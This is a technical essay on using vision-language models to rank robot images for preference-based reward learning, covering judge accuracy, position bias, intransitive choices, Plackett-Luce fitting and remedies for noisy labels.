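*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun et al., 2024) queries the vision-language model twice about each pair of images. In the first call, the model describes both images and discusses whether they differ in how well they achieve the goal. The second call contains no images, only the questions and answers from the first call and a request for a label. The model replies 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the answers are inconclusive or describe no difference. Pairs labelled −1 are not used to train the reward model. The prompt template is the same for every task except for the goal, which is usually a short phrase such as "to open the drawer".

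Unlike the one-shot ranking prompt, this prompt has the model write out a comparison before it decides and allows it to decline to choose. Three later systems combine these features differently: *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), *R2S-Eval* (2026) and *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026).

| Work | What the judge compares | Writes a description or comparison first | Can answer "tie" or "unsure" |
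|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Two images | Yes | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | Two final images with the robot's path drawn on them | Yes | Yes |
| *R2S-Eval* | Two videos | Yes | No |
| Wang, Zhan and colleagues | Two videos | No, it explains afterwards | Yes |
| Katkuri and colleagues | Three to five images | No | No |

A VLM generates its answer from start to finish, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

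If two frames show the drawer equally far open, their order in a complete ranking is a guess. Random guesses are fairly harmless, but if the model breaks ties by something visible, such as the gripper's position, the error is systematic.

An "unsure" option avoids these guesses, but the judge then has to decide when a difference is too small to count. People find this hard too. *EmoPrefer* (2025) studies how well AI judges match human preferences between descriptions of emotions in videos. Its human annotators often couldn't agree on which pairs were ties, so it reports results both with and without ties.

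The two-stage prompt may not produce better training data. Katkuri and colleagues also compared it with a one-shot pairwise prompt using the same VLM, and neither prompt led to clearly better policies.

### How often the labels are right

Wang, Sun and colleagues tested their method on seven simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, three Meta-World tasks with a robot arm (opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, and sweeping a cube into a hole), and three tasks involving cloth, a rope and a glass of water. Gemini-Pro labelled the images for every task except folding cloth, where it did poorly and the team used GPT-4V instead. Both models are now several generations old.

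To check the labels, the team sorted image pairs into ten groups by their difference in true task progress, which the simulator provides, and counted the correct, wrong and "unsure" answers in each group. As the difference grew, correct answers generally became more common, and wrong and "unsure" answers became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and ball tasks. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones on every task.

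Plackett-Luce requires this trend, but a judge with systematic errors could also produce it, for example by always misreading one uncommon kind of image.

The VLM's labels were good enough to train policies. On five tasks, policies trained on them did about as well as policies trained on labels from the simulator's reward function, with three training runs of each. They did worse on folding cloth and better on sweeping the cube. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect that the reward function for sweeping is flawed, because it rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The same function supplied the reference labels for the accuracy check, so some of the VLM's apparent errors on that task may have been correct judgments about the stated goal.

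These results also depended on far more labels than Katkuri and colleagues collected. The query limit was 20,000 for each Meta-World task, compared with 728 rankings in one of their training runs.

Singh and colleagues kept the two-stage prompt but used GPT-4o and drew the path of the robot's hand on the last image of each attempt. Adding the path raised label accuracy by about 15% to 20% on three Meta-World tasks. The improvement was especially large for pairs that differed a lot in progress. So without the path, GPT-4o was getting many of the easier pairs wrong, which fits Plackett-Luce poorly. The likely cause is that a final image doesn't show how the robot got there, and asking GPT-4o more often wouldn't supply that information.

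The upward trend also appears when people supply the reference labels. *PRIMT* (2025) compared a VLM's labels for pairs of robot trajectories with human experts' labels, and the VLM's accuracy generally rose with the visual difference between the trajectories.

More recent models still make many mistakes on robot images. The preprint *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward model trained on over a million trajectories with the RL-VLM-F method running on GPT-5-mini, using 500 pairs from each of several new datasets. The trained model's accuracy was 27.0% higher on pairs of better and worse attempts, and 32.4% higher on pairs in which only one trajectory matched the instruction. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, GPT-5-mini must have scored below about 79% on the first kind of pair and 76% on the second, or below 73% and 68% if the reported gains are percentage points.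 Guessing would give 50%. The comparison favours the trained model, which was given whole videos while GPT-5-mini was given only the last frame of each, though a VLM in the training loop often has equally little information.

Liang and colleagues also tested GVL, another method that prompts a VLM. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, to measure how well it ranked trajectories. GVL scored 0.19 and the trained model scored 0.64. If there were no ties, GVL put about 60% of pairs in the right order and the trained model about 82%. Both rankings come from scores that the methods gave to the trajectories, so GVL's result may understate how well a VLM would do if it compared the trajectories directly.

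Wang, Zhan and colleagues compared judgments of robot videos by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-VL-32B with rankings by human experts. The models agreed with the experts more when they compared videos in pairs than when they scored them.

Agreement between different VLMs also depends on the task. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) used three VLMs to rate robot trajectories. Their ratings mostly agreed on simple tasks but varied more on tasks involving contact, soft objects, stacking or fine spatial detail. The paper then kept the two VLMs whose ratings agreed best, InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3.6-27B. This makes the ratings less variable but doesn't guarantee that they are right, because two models can make the same mistake.

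It is hard to tell from these studies whether VLMs label better or worse than people. *PRIMT* and *TrustRoboReward*, for example, treat human judgments as the correct answer, so they can show how closely a VLM agrees with people but not whether it is more consistent than they are. People also struggle with close comparisons, as the frequent "Not Sure" answers in the study by Ding and colleagues show.

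### Asking again, and changing the order of the images

A judge that follows Plackett-Luce will sometimes contradict itself. If it orders a pair correctly with probability p, two independent answers will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That probability is 61% for a score gap of 1, 79% for a gap of 2, and 96% for a gap of 4. So a changed answer isn't necessarily a problem for the Plackett-Luce model, but it is if the answer depends on something irrelevant, such as which image comes first in the prompt.

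A common test for position bias is to swap the two items and ask again. *EmoPrefer* defines swap consistency as the share of pairs for which the judge prefers the same item both times. A judge that always picks the first item has a swap consistency of zero, even though its answer never changes when the order stays the same. But an unbiased, noisy judge can also have low swap consistency, only 61% if the two items' scores differ by 1. To separate position bias from noise, we also need to measure how often the judge changes its answer when the order stays the same.

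In May 2026, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (*Same Evidence, Different Answer*, 2026) gave 18 multimodal models questions about sets of images, most of them medical. They asked each question six times with the images in different orders and counted it as unstable if the answer changed even once. They left out questions that referred to an image by its position. To see how often answers changed without reordering, they also asked two Gemini models each question six times with the images in the same order, with the temperature set to 0 to minimise randomness in the output.

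| Model | Questions with a changed answer, images reordered | Questions with a changed answer, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 10% | 3% |
| Gemini-Flash 3 | 14% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | no figure |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 15% | no figure |
| ChatGPT 5.4-mini | 31% | no figure |
| Average of all 18 models | 24% | no figure |

The order of the images clearly affected Gemini-Pro 3.1. Gemini-Flash 3 would look much more similar without the second column, but most of its apparent position bias was ordinary inconsistency, since 10% of its answers changed even when the order didn't.

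These questions have a few fixed answers, and the images don't show robots. I expect models to change their answers more often when ranking several frames from a replay buffer, because there are more possible answers and many of the frames will be nearly identical. GPT-5.6 Luna was not among the 18 models.

Earlier work on still images found similar effects. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) shuffled the images in standard benchmarks. The accuracy of OpenFlamingo, an older open model, ranged from 30% to 38% on one benchmark depending on the order, and GPT-4o also changed some of its answers and the reasons it gave for them. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) found that, over five shuffles, models' attention to the relevant image stayed fairly stable while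 their accuracy varied much more. This suggests that a model can attend to the right image and still fail to use it well.

In the tests by Paruchuri and colleagues, more capable models changed their answers less often, but reordering changed some answers from all 18 models. Prompting didn't reliably help. Having Gemini-Pro 3.1 restate the evidence in a standard form before answering cut the share of unstable answers from 30% to 18% on a set of medical text questions, but left it at 29% on visual mathematics problems. A larger reasoning budget reduced the share from 41% to 28% on the medical text questions. This is a reason to be cautious about rankings a model produces with its reasoning turned off, although the evidence comes from text questions.

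A simple precaution is to ask the model twice and discard the label if the answers differ. Across a mix of text and image questions, this raised accuracy on the remaining answers from 62.9% to 64.8%, but it required twice as many queries and discarded about a fifth of the questions. Asking the model how confident it is would take less compute but be less reliable. In another text-based test, all seven models that Paruchuri and colleagues tried were overconfident, and their answers changed 9 to 62 percentage points more often than their stated confidence implied.

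High repeatability has a drawback for Plackett-Luce, which relies on errors being random and new in each ranking. Gemini-Pro 3.1 gave the same answer all six times on 97% of the questions in the repeated test, so asking a question again will rarely reveal a mistake. Errors can then average out only if they differ between similar images or between different arrangements of the same images. Katkuri and colleagues draw new frames at random for every query, which should at least keep position bias from consistently favouring one kind of image.

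### Cycles that a ranking hides

A judge's pairwise choices are transitive if, whenever it picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. If it picks C over A instead, the choices form a cycle, and no set of scores can reproduce all three choices.

A careful judge can produce a cycle just by following the button-press instructions. Suppose the judge can see a two-pixel difference in shaft length but not a one-pixel difference.

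| Image | Visible shaft | Fingertips |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 pixels | Far from the button |
| B | 11 pixels | Closer |
| C | 12 pixels | Touching the button |

A and B look equal in shaft length, so the judge compares their fingertips and prefers B. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But the difference in shaft length between A and C is visible, so the judge prefers A to C, and its three preferences form a cycle.

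If we fit Bradley-Terry to these three answers, all three images get the same score, which is reasonable because the judge has no consistent order for them. But a judge that ranks all three images at once has to break the cycle, because a single ranking is always transitive. If it answers C, B, A, either loss will push C's score above A's, even though the button in C is the least pressed, and we can't tell from the ranking whether the judge's pairwise preferences are transitive.

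Cycles might still occur across rankings if the same images appeared together in several of them. This would almost never happen in Katkuri and colleagues' experiment, because the rankings cover so few of the possible pairs in the buffer.

Wang, Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to make pairwise judgments of robot data within small groups, such as videos of attempts at the same task. Cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of the groups, and human experts then relabelled those groups. A judge that chose at random for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

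The rate of cycles is also low by the standards of a Bradley-Terry model. For three items with equally spaced scores and independent answers, the model predicts a rate below 1% only when neighbouring scores differ by at least about 2.6, which means the judge orders neighbouring items correctly at least 93% of the time. So either most of the differences were easy to judge, or GPT-5-mini's errors were consistent with each other. Transitivity is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always favours the same irrelevant feature also produces no cycles.

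There are two further reasons to be cautious about the figure. The judge could avoid contradictory choices on close pairs by calling them ties. Also, no group had more than three items, so each contained at most one possible triangle, compared with ten in a list of five.

### The same pair, alone and in a list

Under Plackett-Luce, adding images to a list doesn't change how often the judge ranks A above B, but this may not hold for a VLM. With more images in the prompt, the VLM could compare them less thoroughly, or a third image could lead it to compare A and B on a different feature.

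Testing whether a VLM's pairwise answers agree with its rankings requires collecting both for the same images. Katkuri and colleagues collected both from the same VLM, but in separate training runs with different images, so the answers can't be matched. Some disagreement would be normal, since a noisy VLM's answers also vary when the same pairwise questions are repeated. The test should therefore measure whether the pairwise answers differ from the rankings more often than from a second set of pairwise answers.

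Wang, Zhan and colleagues compared pairwise labels with scores from 1 to 5 for the same items. In 20.15% of the pairs in their training data, the item that lost the direct comparison had the higher score. This shows that the format of the question can change which of two items a VLM prefers. Rankings would probably agree with pairwise labels more often than scores do, because rankings and pairwise labels are both relative judgments, while a score requires an absolute standard.

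A team could directly check the consistency of the VLM's rankings in Katkuri and colleagues' setup by resubmitting 100 lists of five images that the VLM had already ranked. The team would submit each list once unchanged, once with the images in reverse order, and once as ten separate pairs. This would test repeatability, position bias, transitivity, and the agreement between pairs and lists on the same images. It would take 1,200 queries, less than twice the number in one training run.

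## What wrong labels do to a Plackett-Luce reward

Plackett-Luce assumes that a judge's errors are random, independent and most likely to change the order of images with similar scores. Some VLM errors break these assumptions and still do little harm, while others change what the robot learns.

### Errors that average out and errors that turn into reward

Katkuri and colleagues' ranking prompt requires a complete order even when the images look alike. Suppose two frames show the drawer equally far open and the judge orders them at random. Over many rankings, each frame comes first about half the time, so the gradients cancel and the fitted reward model gives both frames the same score. These labels waste queries, but they don't teach the robot to prefer either frame.

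If the judge instead prefers the frame with the gripper nearer the handle in 90% of ties, and nothing else in the data contradicts this, the fit gives that frame an advantage of log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, which is more than the gap between A and C in the worked example. This could matter most early in training, when the robot can't yet open the drawer. The buffer then fills with frames of a closed drawer, so most lists consist largely of ties.

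A consistent tie-breaker can also help. Until the robot first touches the button, every frame shows the same length of shaft, so only the button prompt's tie-breaking rule about fingertips guides the robot towards the button.

If the program shuffles the images, position bias acts as extra noise, which shrinks the gaps between fitted scores but preserves their order. Suppose the judge adds 1 to the perceived score of whichever image comes first in a pair. With a true gap of 1, the better image wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, or 69% overall, so the fitted gap is 0.80. A bias of 2 would reduce it to 0.45. If the program instead showed frames in the order the robot recorded them, the bias would always favour earlier or later frames, and the reward model would learn that preference.

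Shuffling does not correct a judge that responds to the wrong feature. Suppose the judge adds 1.5 to a frame's score whenever the gripper touches the handle, whether or not the drawer has moved. Its rankings then follow Plackett-Luce exactly, but with the wrong scores. More labels reduce the random error but do not remove the extra 1.5, and checking how well the model fits the rankings would not reveal the problem. A frame with the drawer closed and the gripper on the handle would outscore a frame with the drawer partly open and the gripper off the handle, even if the second frame's true score is higher by 1. The robot might therefore learn to hold the handle without pulling it.

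Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) make this argument more generally in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* They prove that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choices are closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the labeller's actual choices, with more weight on pairs the labeller compares more often. With unlimited data, the fit therefore recovers the labeller's preferences as far as scores can represent them, whether or not those preferences are correct. The paper mentions AI labelling systems as a source of comparisons that may not come from underlying scores. Its theorem is about pairs, but maximum likelihood on full rankings has the same property, with the divergence measured between distributions over rankings.

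The instruction in the door prompt to judge the angle and not the gripper is meant to prevent this kind of error. The error has to be prevented during labelling, because no later step in the training loop would correct it.

### Whether VLM errors are the harmless kind

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the damage from VLM errors with the damage from random ones. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL to judge pairs of images in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and moving a ball into a goal (Soccer). They also trained policies on labels with the same share flipped at random, regardless of how hard each pair was to judge. Higher returns are better.

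| Task and judge | Wrong labels | Return with VLM labels | Return with random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7B | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32B | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72B | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer, 7B | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer, 32B | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer, 72B | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

The first row is the best evidence that VLM errors can be fairly harmless. The smallest model was wrong almost half the time, yet the policy still learned, whereas training failed when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wrong labels were on similar images, where mistakes are likely under Plackett-Luce and do little harm.

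The other rows don't support a general conclusion. With the two larger judges, the CartPole policies did better with random flips than with the VLM's own errors, and no policy solved Soccer under either kind of noise. Li and colleagues ran the larger models with only one random seed, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Their experiments with scripted errors show that mistakes on close pairs can do harm. In one condition, they flipped every label on the pairs that the current reward model scored most nearly equal, up to a fixed share of the data. In Plackett-Luce, the error rate on close pairs approaches 50% but never exceeds it. A judge that always gets close pairs wrong supplies false information that averaging won't remove. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, flipping 40% of labels in this way reduced the return to 2, compared with 309 for random flips. But on a walking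 task, flips on close pairs did no more damage than random ones at rates of 10% to 30%. The effect evidently depends on the task, and the reward model may be wrong about which pairs are close.

### One misread image spoils several pairs

A judge that misreads one image in a pair produces one wrong label, but a judge that misreads the best image in a list of K and puts it last reverses K − 1 of the implied pairs. That is two of the three pairs in a list of three, and four of the ten in a list of five. Plackett-Luce allows for this because one large error in an image's perceived score is enough to move it past all the others. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives the best image about a 5% chance of coming last. Rank-breaking treats the reversed pairs as separate mistakes.

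The table compares the two losses on the correct order and on two wrong ones. In BCA, the judge puts the best image last, and in CAB it puts the worst image first. A positive derivative means training lowers the image's score.

| Order | Loss function | Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Full likelihood | 0.72 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| ABC | Pairs | 0.75 | −0.39 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
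| BCA | Full likelihood | 3.54 | 1.55 | −0.76 | −0.79 |
| BCA | Pairs | 3.75 | 1.61 | −1.00 | −0.61 |
| CAB | Full likelihood | 2.72 | 0.40 | 0.51 | −0.91 |
| CAB | Pairs | 3.75 | 0.61 | 1.00 | −1.61 |

Both losses push the scores several times harder for a wrong ranking than for a correct one. They push about equally hard when the ranking puts the best image last, but when it puts the worst image first, the pair loss pushes that image's score up almost twice as hard as the full likelihood does. This is because the full likelihood counts each image as chosen only once, so the upward push on any image is at most 1, however long the list. In the pair loss, the first-place image wins K − 1 separate comparisons, so the push can approach K − 1. The last-place image loses K − 1 times under either loss.

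We can also calculate the scores the model learns if 90% of the rankings follow Plackett-Luce with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 10% all have the same wrong order.

| Order of every tenth ranking | Fitted scores, full likelihood | Fitted scores, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| BCA (best image last) | 1.41, 0.90, 0 | 1.52, 0.99, 0 |
| CAB (worst image first) | 1.62, 0.64, 0 | 1.52, 0.53, 0 |

In all four cases the rewards keep their order, but the gaps between them shrink. The full likelihood does somewhat worse when the judge underrates a good image and somewhat better when it overrates a bad one. Overrating is probably the more dangerous mistake, because the policy is trained to produce whatever scores well. The choice of loss matters much less here than the wrong rankings.

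### A judge that never changes its answer

Plackett-Luce infers the gap between two items' scores from how often the judge reverses their order. If the judge always gives the same order, the loss on that pair is log(1 + exp(−gap)), which keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. If gradient descent adjusts the scores directly, each tenfold increase in training steps eventually adds about 2.3 to the gap. The gap grows this way whether the repeated label is right or wrong.

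Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study what such extreme preferences do to predictions about pairs that the judge has never compared. Take three frames i, j and k, and write p_ik for the probability that the judge prefers i to k. In a Bradley-Terry model, two of the pairwise probabilities determine the third:

p_ij = 1 / [1 + (1 − p_ik)(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik · p_kj)]

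In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the data give p_ik = 0.99 and p_kj = 0.02. For instance, k could be a frame with a drawer closed, and i and j two frames with it open. Both i and j clearly beat k, but the data contain no direct comparison between them. Two hypothetical trained models match p_kj exactly, but one overestimates p_ik by about 0.01 and the other underestimates it by about the same amount.

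| Learned p_ik | Predicted p_ij, from the equation |
|---|---|
| 0.9801 | 0.501 |
| 0.99 (as in the data) | 0.669 |
| 0.9999 | 0.995 |

One model gives the two open drawers equal probability, and the other gives one of them a probability close to 1. The paper reports the last value as 0.96 and later as 0.95, but its equation gives 0.995, which makes the argument slightly stronger.

The jump occurs because a small difference in probability near 1 corresponds to a large difference in score. A probability of 0.9801 corresponds to a score gap of 3.9, and 0.9999 to a gap of 9.2. 728 rankings are far too few to tell the two apart, which would require distinguishing two errors per hundred comparisons from one per ten thousand.

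Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a trained language model. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds, using a method that learns directly from pairs. They fixed one preference at 99%, varied another, and left the third out of the data. Fairly small changes in the data sometimes moved the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. Not all of these jumps occurred where the theory predicts them. The researchers suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may explain this. The experiment didn't include rankings.

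To compare Bradley-Terry with Plackett-Luce, they call a prediction M-sensitive where it changes more than M times as fast as one of the probabilities it depends on. They then calculate the area of the region where this happens, for any M above 1:

- Bradley-Terry: ½ log[(M − 1)/(M + 1)] + [1/(2√M)] log[(√M + 1)/(√M − 1)]
- Plackett-Luce: β² / (6αM²)

Here α is greater than 1 and rises with the length of the list, while β is less than 1 and falls. The area is always smaller for Plackett-Luce than for Bradley-Terry. For M = 2, it is less than 0.042, compared with 0.074. Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that Plackett-Luce is more robust and that its robustness increases with list length.

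I don't think the theorem supports that conclusion for reward learning, because the two areas measure different things. The Bradley-Terry area concerns how one pairwise probability responds to two others, while the Plackett-Luce area concerns how the probability of a whole ranking responds to the probabilities of two other rankings. The two models are identical when K = 2, but the Plackett-Luce formula then gives α = β = 1 and an area of 1/(6M²), roughly half the Bradley-Terry area. At least this part of the difference therefore comes from the choice of variables.

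The reward model also outputs the same thing in both cases, a score for each image. By Luce's axiom, a fitted Plackett-Luce model's pairwise predictions are Bradley-Terry predictions, so the three-drawer example applies to them unchanged. A list containing all three frames would help, because the judge would then compare i with j directly, but rank-breaking uses that comparison too.

### Why a bounded reward helps

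Katkuri and colleagues use a reward network that scores one frame at a time and ends in a tanh function, which keeps each score between −1 and 1. If these scores enter the likelihood unscaled, two scores can't differ by more than 2, so the model can't give either ordering of a pair a probability above 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88. In a list of five, the highest probability it can give any frame of ranking first is 1/(1 + 4exp(−2)) ≈ 0.65.

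This cap protects against a judge that never changes its answer, since repeated labels can only push two scores to opposite ends of the range. It also limits the sensitivity that Xu and Kankanhalli describe. In their example, p_ij changes about 22 times as fast as p_ik, but with all gaps between −2 and 2, that ratio can't exceed 2.4.

Zhu and colleagues also assume bounded rewards. Their error bound for the full likelihood contains a factor of exp(4R), where R is the largest absolute reward allowed. The factor is about 55 for R = 1 and about 3,000 for R = 2. Such bounds are often loose, but it makes sense that this one grows with R, because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome provides little information about the size of the reward gap.

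This protection depends on how the program scales and combines the rewards. The paper's hyperparameters also list "reward clipping" at 5, which would have no effect on outputs between −1 and 1. If the program instead rescales the rewards to a range of −5 to 5 before computing the loss, the cap on confidence rises to 0.99995 and hardly matters. The cap effectively disappears if the judge compares segments, because the model then adds up the rewards, and the gap over 50 steps can reach 100.

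Bounding the reward between −1 and 1 also forces the model to treat even the clearest comparison as one that the judge gets wrong 12% of the time. And the bound doesn't correct for a judge that responds to the wrong feature, since a reward for touching the handle fits within it just as well as a reward for opening the drawer.

Early stopping has the same weakness. Katkuri and colleagues hold out 20% of the preferences for validation and stop fitting after five epochs (passes through the data) without improvement. This limits how far apart the scores get, but a systematic error affects the held-out labels too, so validation can't detect it.

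### Changing the questions

The simplest remedy is to let the VLM mark a pair as unsure and then drop that pair. RL-VLM-F does this, and so does *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025), which used Gemini-1.5-Flash to label pairs for opening a drawer. Even with this option, *TREND* reports that 36.4% of the labels were wrong. No experiment described so far trains the same system with and without the "unsure" option, so its separate effect is unknown.

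Dropping near-ties can also worsen runaway score gaps. When the judge sometimes orders a near-tied pair one way and sometimes the other, those labels train the model to give the two items similar scores. Without them, the training data consists mostly of pairs that the judge orders the same way every time.

A better option for rankings may be to keep the ties and model them. *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) presents a software package that extends Plackett-Luce to allow ties, so a judge could answer "A first, then B and C equal". The ranking would then record that B and C are close, and the judge would not have to guess their order.

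Asking the vision-language model again with the images in a different order can expose position bias and some random errors. In tests by Paruchuri and colleagues, which didn't involve robot images, this doubled the number of queries but raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Katkuri and colleagues don't describe any repeated or reordered queries.

If the errors are random, it is probably better to use the extra queries to rank new images, because that also covers more of the buffer. In a small door-closing test, Katkuri and colleagues raised the number of rankings per iteration from one to five, using lists of three images chosen to show different stages of the task. Mean success rose from 25% to 62%, but nearly all of the increase came from one of the three training runs.

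### Changing the loss or the model

The usual loss gives wrong labels a lot of influence. Suppose the judge mistakenly ranks C above A, and the reward model gives that order a probability of 0.12. The loss then pushes the two scores together with a gradient of size 0.88, while a correct label would push them apart with a gradient of only 0.12. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes the mean absolute error as better suited to noisy labels. This loss is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the judge's answer, and its gradient has the same size, 0.10, for both labels. Luu and colleagues have used it with VLM feedback in ERL-VLM, a rating-based system.

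Suppose the loss is one minus the probability that the model gives to the judge's label. If the judge flips each label with probability ε, the expected loss is ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), where q is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. For any ε below one half, this is smallest when q = 1, so random flips don't change which order minimizes the expected loss. But the best reward gap is then infinite even for a noisy judge. Plackett-Luce uses the judge's mistakes to estimate the size of the gap, and this loss discards that information. It would need a bounded reward to keep the gap finite.

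Applying the same idea to whole rankings would make learning start very slowly. The gradient of 1 − P(ranking) is P(ranking) times the usual gradient, and an untrained model gives each order of five images a probability of 1/120.

Statisticians have also made Plackett-Luce itself more tolerant of bad rankings:

- *Revealing subgroup structure in ranked data using a Bayesian WAND* (2018) assumes a mixture of informative and uninformative rankings. For example, if we expect a fifth of rankings to be pure guesses, the order BCA in our example has a 59% chance of being one, compared with 8% for ABC. The fit can then give BCA less weight.
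- *Fast and Robust Rank Aggregation against Model Misspecification* (2019) assumes that the observed rankings are slightly corrupted versions of ones that follow the model. It weights the evidence from N rankings by α/(α + N), so together they never count for more than α rankings. This prevents overconfidence. But it weights all rankings equally, so a systematic error still pulls the scores in the same direction.
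- Han (2018), in *DATELINE*, combines a neural network with a Plackett-Luce model that weights rankings by the quality of the worker who made them. With a single VLM as the judge, there are no other workers to compare it with, although a team could use several VLMs.

All three predate the use of VLMs as judges, and they were designed for other kinds of ranking data.

### Filtering out suspicious labels

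Several methods from preference-based reinforcement learning try to identify wrong labels during training, on the assumption that a label is more likely to be wrong if the reward model assigns it a low probability. RIME keeps labels that agree with the model's predictions and flips some of those that strongly disagree. TREND trains three reward models at once. Each model selects the 60% of pairs in a batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the next model trains on them. This exchange is meant to keep each model from reinforcing its own mistakes.

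TREND has the most direct evidence with VLM labels. On the drawer task, where Gemini-1.5-Flash got 36.4% of labels wrong, RL-VLM-F succeeded in about 20% of attempts and TREND in about 90%. But TREND also learns from a few expert demonstrations, and adding one to RL-VLM-F raised its success to about 40%. The remaining difference comes from TREND's label filtering and perhaps from a second demonstration, since Huang and colleagues list two for TREND on this task.

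A separate test with scripted labels helps isolate the filter's effect. With 40% of labels flipped at random on a button-pressing task, a standard method failed completely, the filter alone reached about 40% success, and the filter with one demonstration reached about 90%. On a hammering task with the same noise, filtering raised the share of correct labels in the training data from 60% to about 80%. When Gemini labeled these two tasks, up to half of its labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. A filter can learn to recognize plausible labels only if most of the labels are correct.

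Filters also work less well when errors have a pattern. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods that don't filter, using several kinds of scripted noise. RIME came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on a walking task and 44% on a four-legged robot. One of the four methods chosen at random would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on the last two tasks and worse on the first. They didn't test RIME on lists.

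If the judge always ranks frames with the gripper on the handle higher, the reward model soon learns the same bias, and the filter then keeps the wrong labels and may reject correct ones. Filtering rankings also requires choosing what to remove. A list of five with one misread image contains four wrong pairs and six that may be correct. Discarding the whole list loses those six, but after rank-breaking the filter could drop only the wrong pairs.

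Correcting a systematic error requires information from outside the VLM, such as TREND's demonstrations. *Preference VLM* (2025) fine-tunes the VLM itself on a small amount of human feedback and also uses training methods that tolerate noisy labels. A person who sees the VLM reward a closed drawer can correct that preference directly, but more rankings from the same VLM would not correct it.

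## How many observations to rank at once

A longer list gives the reward model more comparisons per VLM request, but it also makes the VLM's task harder and its rankings less reliable. The best length depends on this trade-off, so Katkuri and colleagues tried lists of three, four and five images.

### What each extra image adds

K images have K! possible orders, so a correct ranking carries at most log₂(K!) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. It carries that much only if every order was equally likely beforehand. The number of implied pairs, K(K−1)/2, grows faster and overstates the gain because the pairs aren't independent. If the judge ranks A above B and B above C, A must also be above C. Five images form ten pairs, and ten independent yes-or-no answers could form 1,024 patterns, but only 120 of those patterns correspond to a ranking.

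Counting bits also doesn't account for noise in the judge's choices, but Fisher information does. It measures how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, and doubling it halves the variance of the best estimate. Suppose the judge follows Plackett-Luce, the reward is linear in the images' features, and the program randomly draws images with nearly equal scores. Picking the best of m images then gives information proportional to 1 − 1/m. A ranking of five consists of picks from five, four, three and two images, which together give 4/5 + 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 2.72. A single pair gives 1/2, so the ranking gives as much information as 5.4 separate pairs, about half of the ten pairs it implies.

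| Ranking size K | Implied pairs | Bits in a correct ranking, at most | Worth of a full ranking, in separate pairs | Worth of picking only the best, in separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.4 | 1.6 |

The gain per image is smaller than the gain per query. A ranking of five uses 2.5 times as many images as a pair, so each image contributes about 2.2 times as much information as it would in a pair. By the same formula, this ratio stays below four for lists of any length.

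### The closest pair gets closer

Suppose progress on a task runs from 0 to 1, and the program draws K frames whose progress is independent and uniform over that range. How far apart in progress are the two closest frames?

We first need the probability that all K − 1 neighbouring gaps are larger than some distance x. Cut a length x out of every gap. The K points now lie in an interval of length 1 − (K−1)x, and each arrangement of points in that shorter interval corresponds to exactly one arrangement in the original interval with wide enough gaps. The probability is therefore

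P(smallest gap > x) = [1 − (K−1)x]^K

for x up to 1/(K−1), and zero beyond that. The expected value of a quantity that can't be negative is the area under this curve:

E[smallest gap] = ∫₀^{1/(K−1)} [1 − (K−1)x]^K dx = 1/[(K−1)(K+1)] = 1/(K² − 1)

When the judge ranks five frames, the closest two differ by about 4% of the task on average, compared with 33% when it ranks only two. About two-thirds of five-frame lists contain a pair less than 5% apart.

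| Ranking size K | Expected smallest gap | Chance that some pair is within 0.05 | Chance of at least two frames without progress, if 80% of the buffer has none | Chance of at least one frame with progress, in the same buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 10% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 27% | 90% | 49% |
| 4 | 1/15 | 48% | 97% | 59% |
| 5 | 1/24 | 67% | 99% | 67% |

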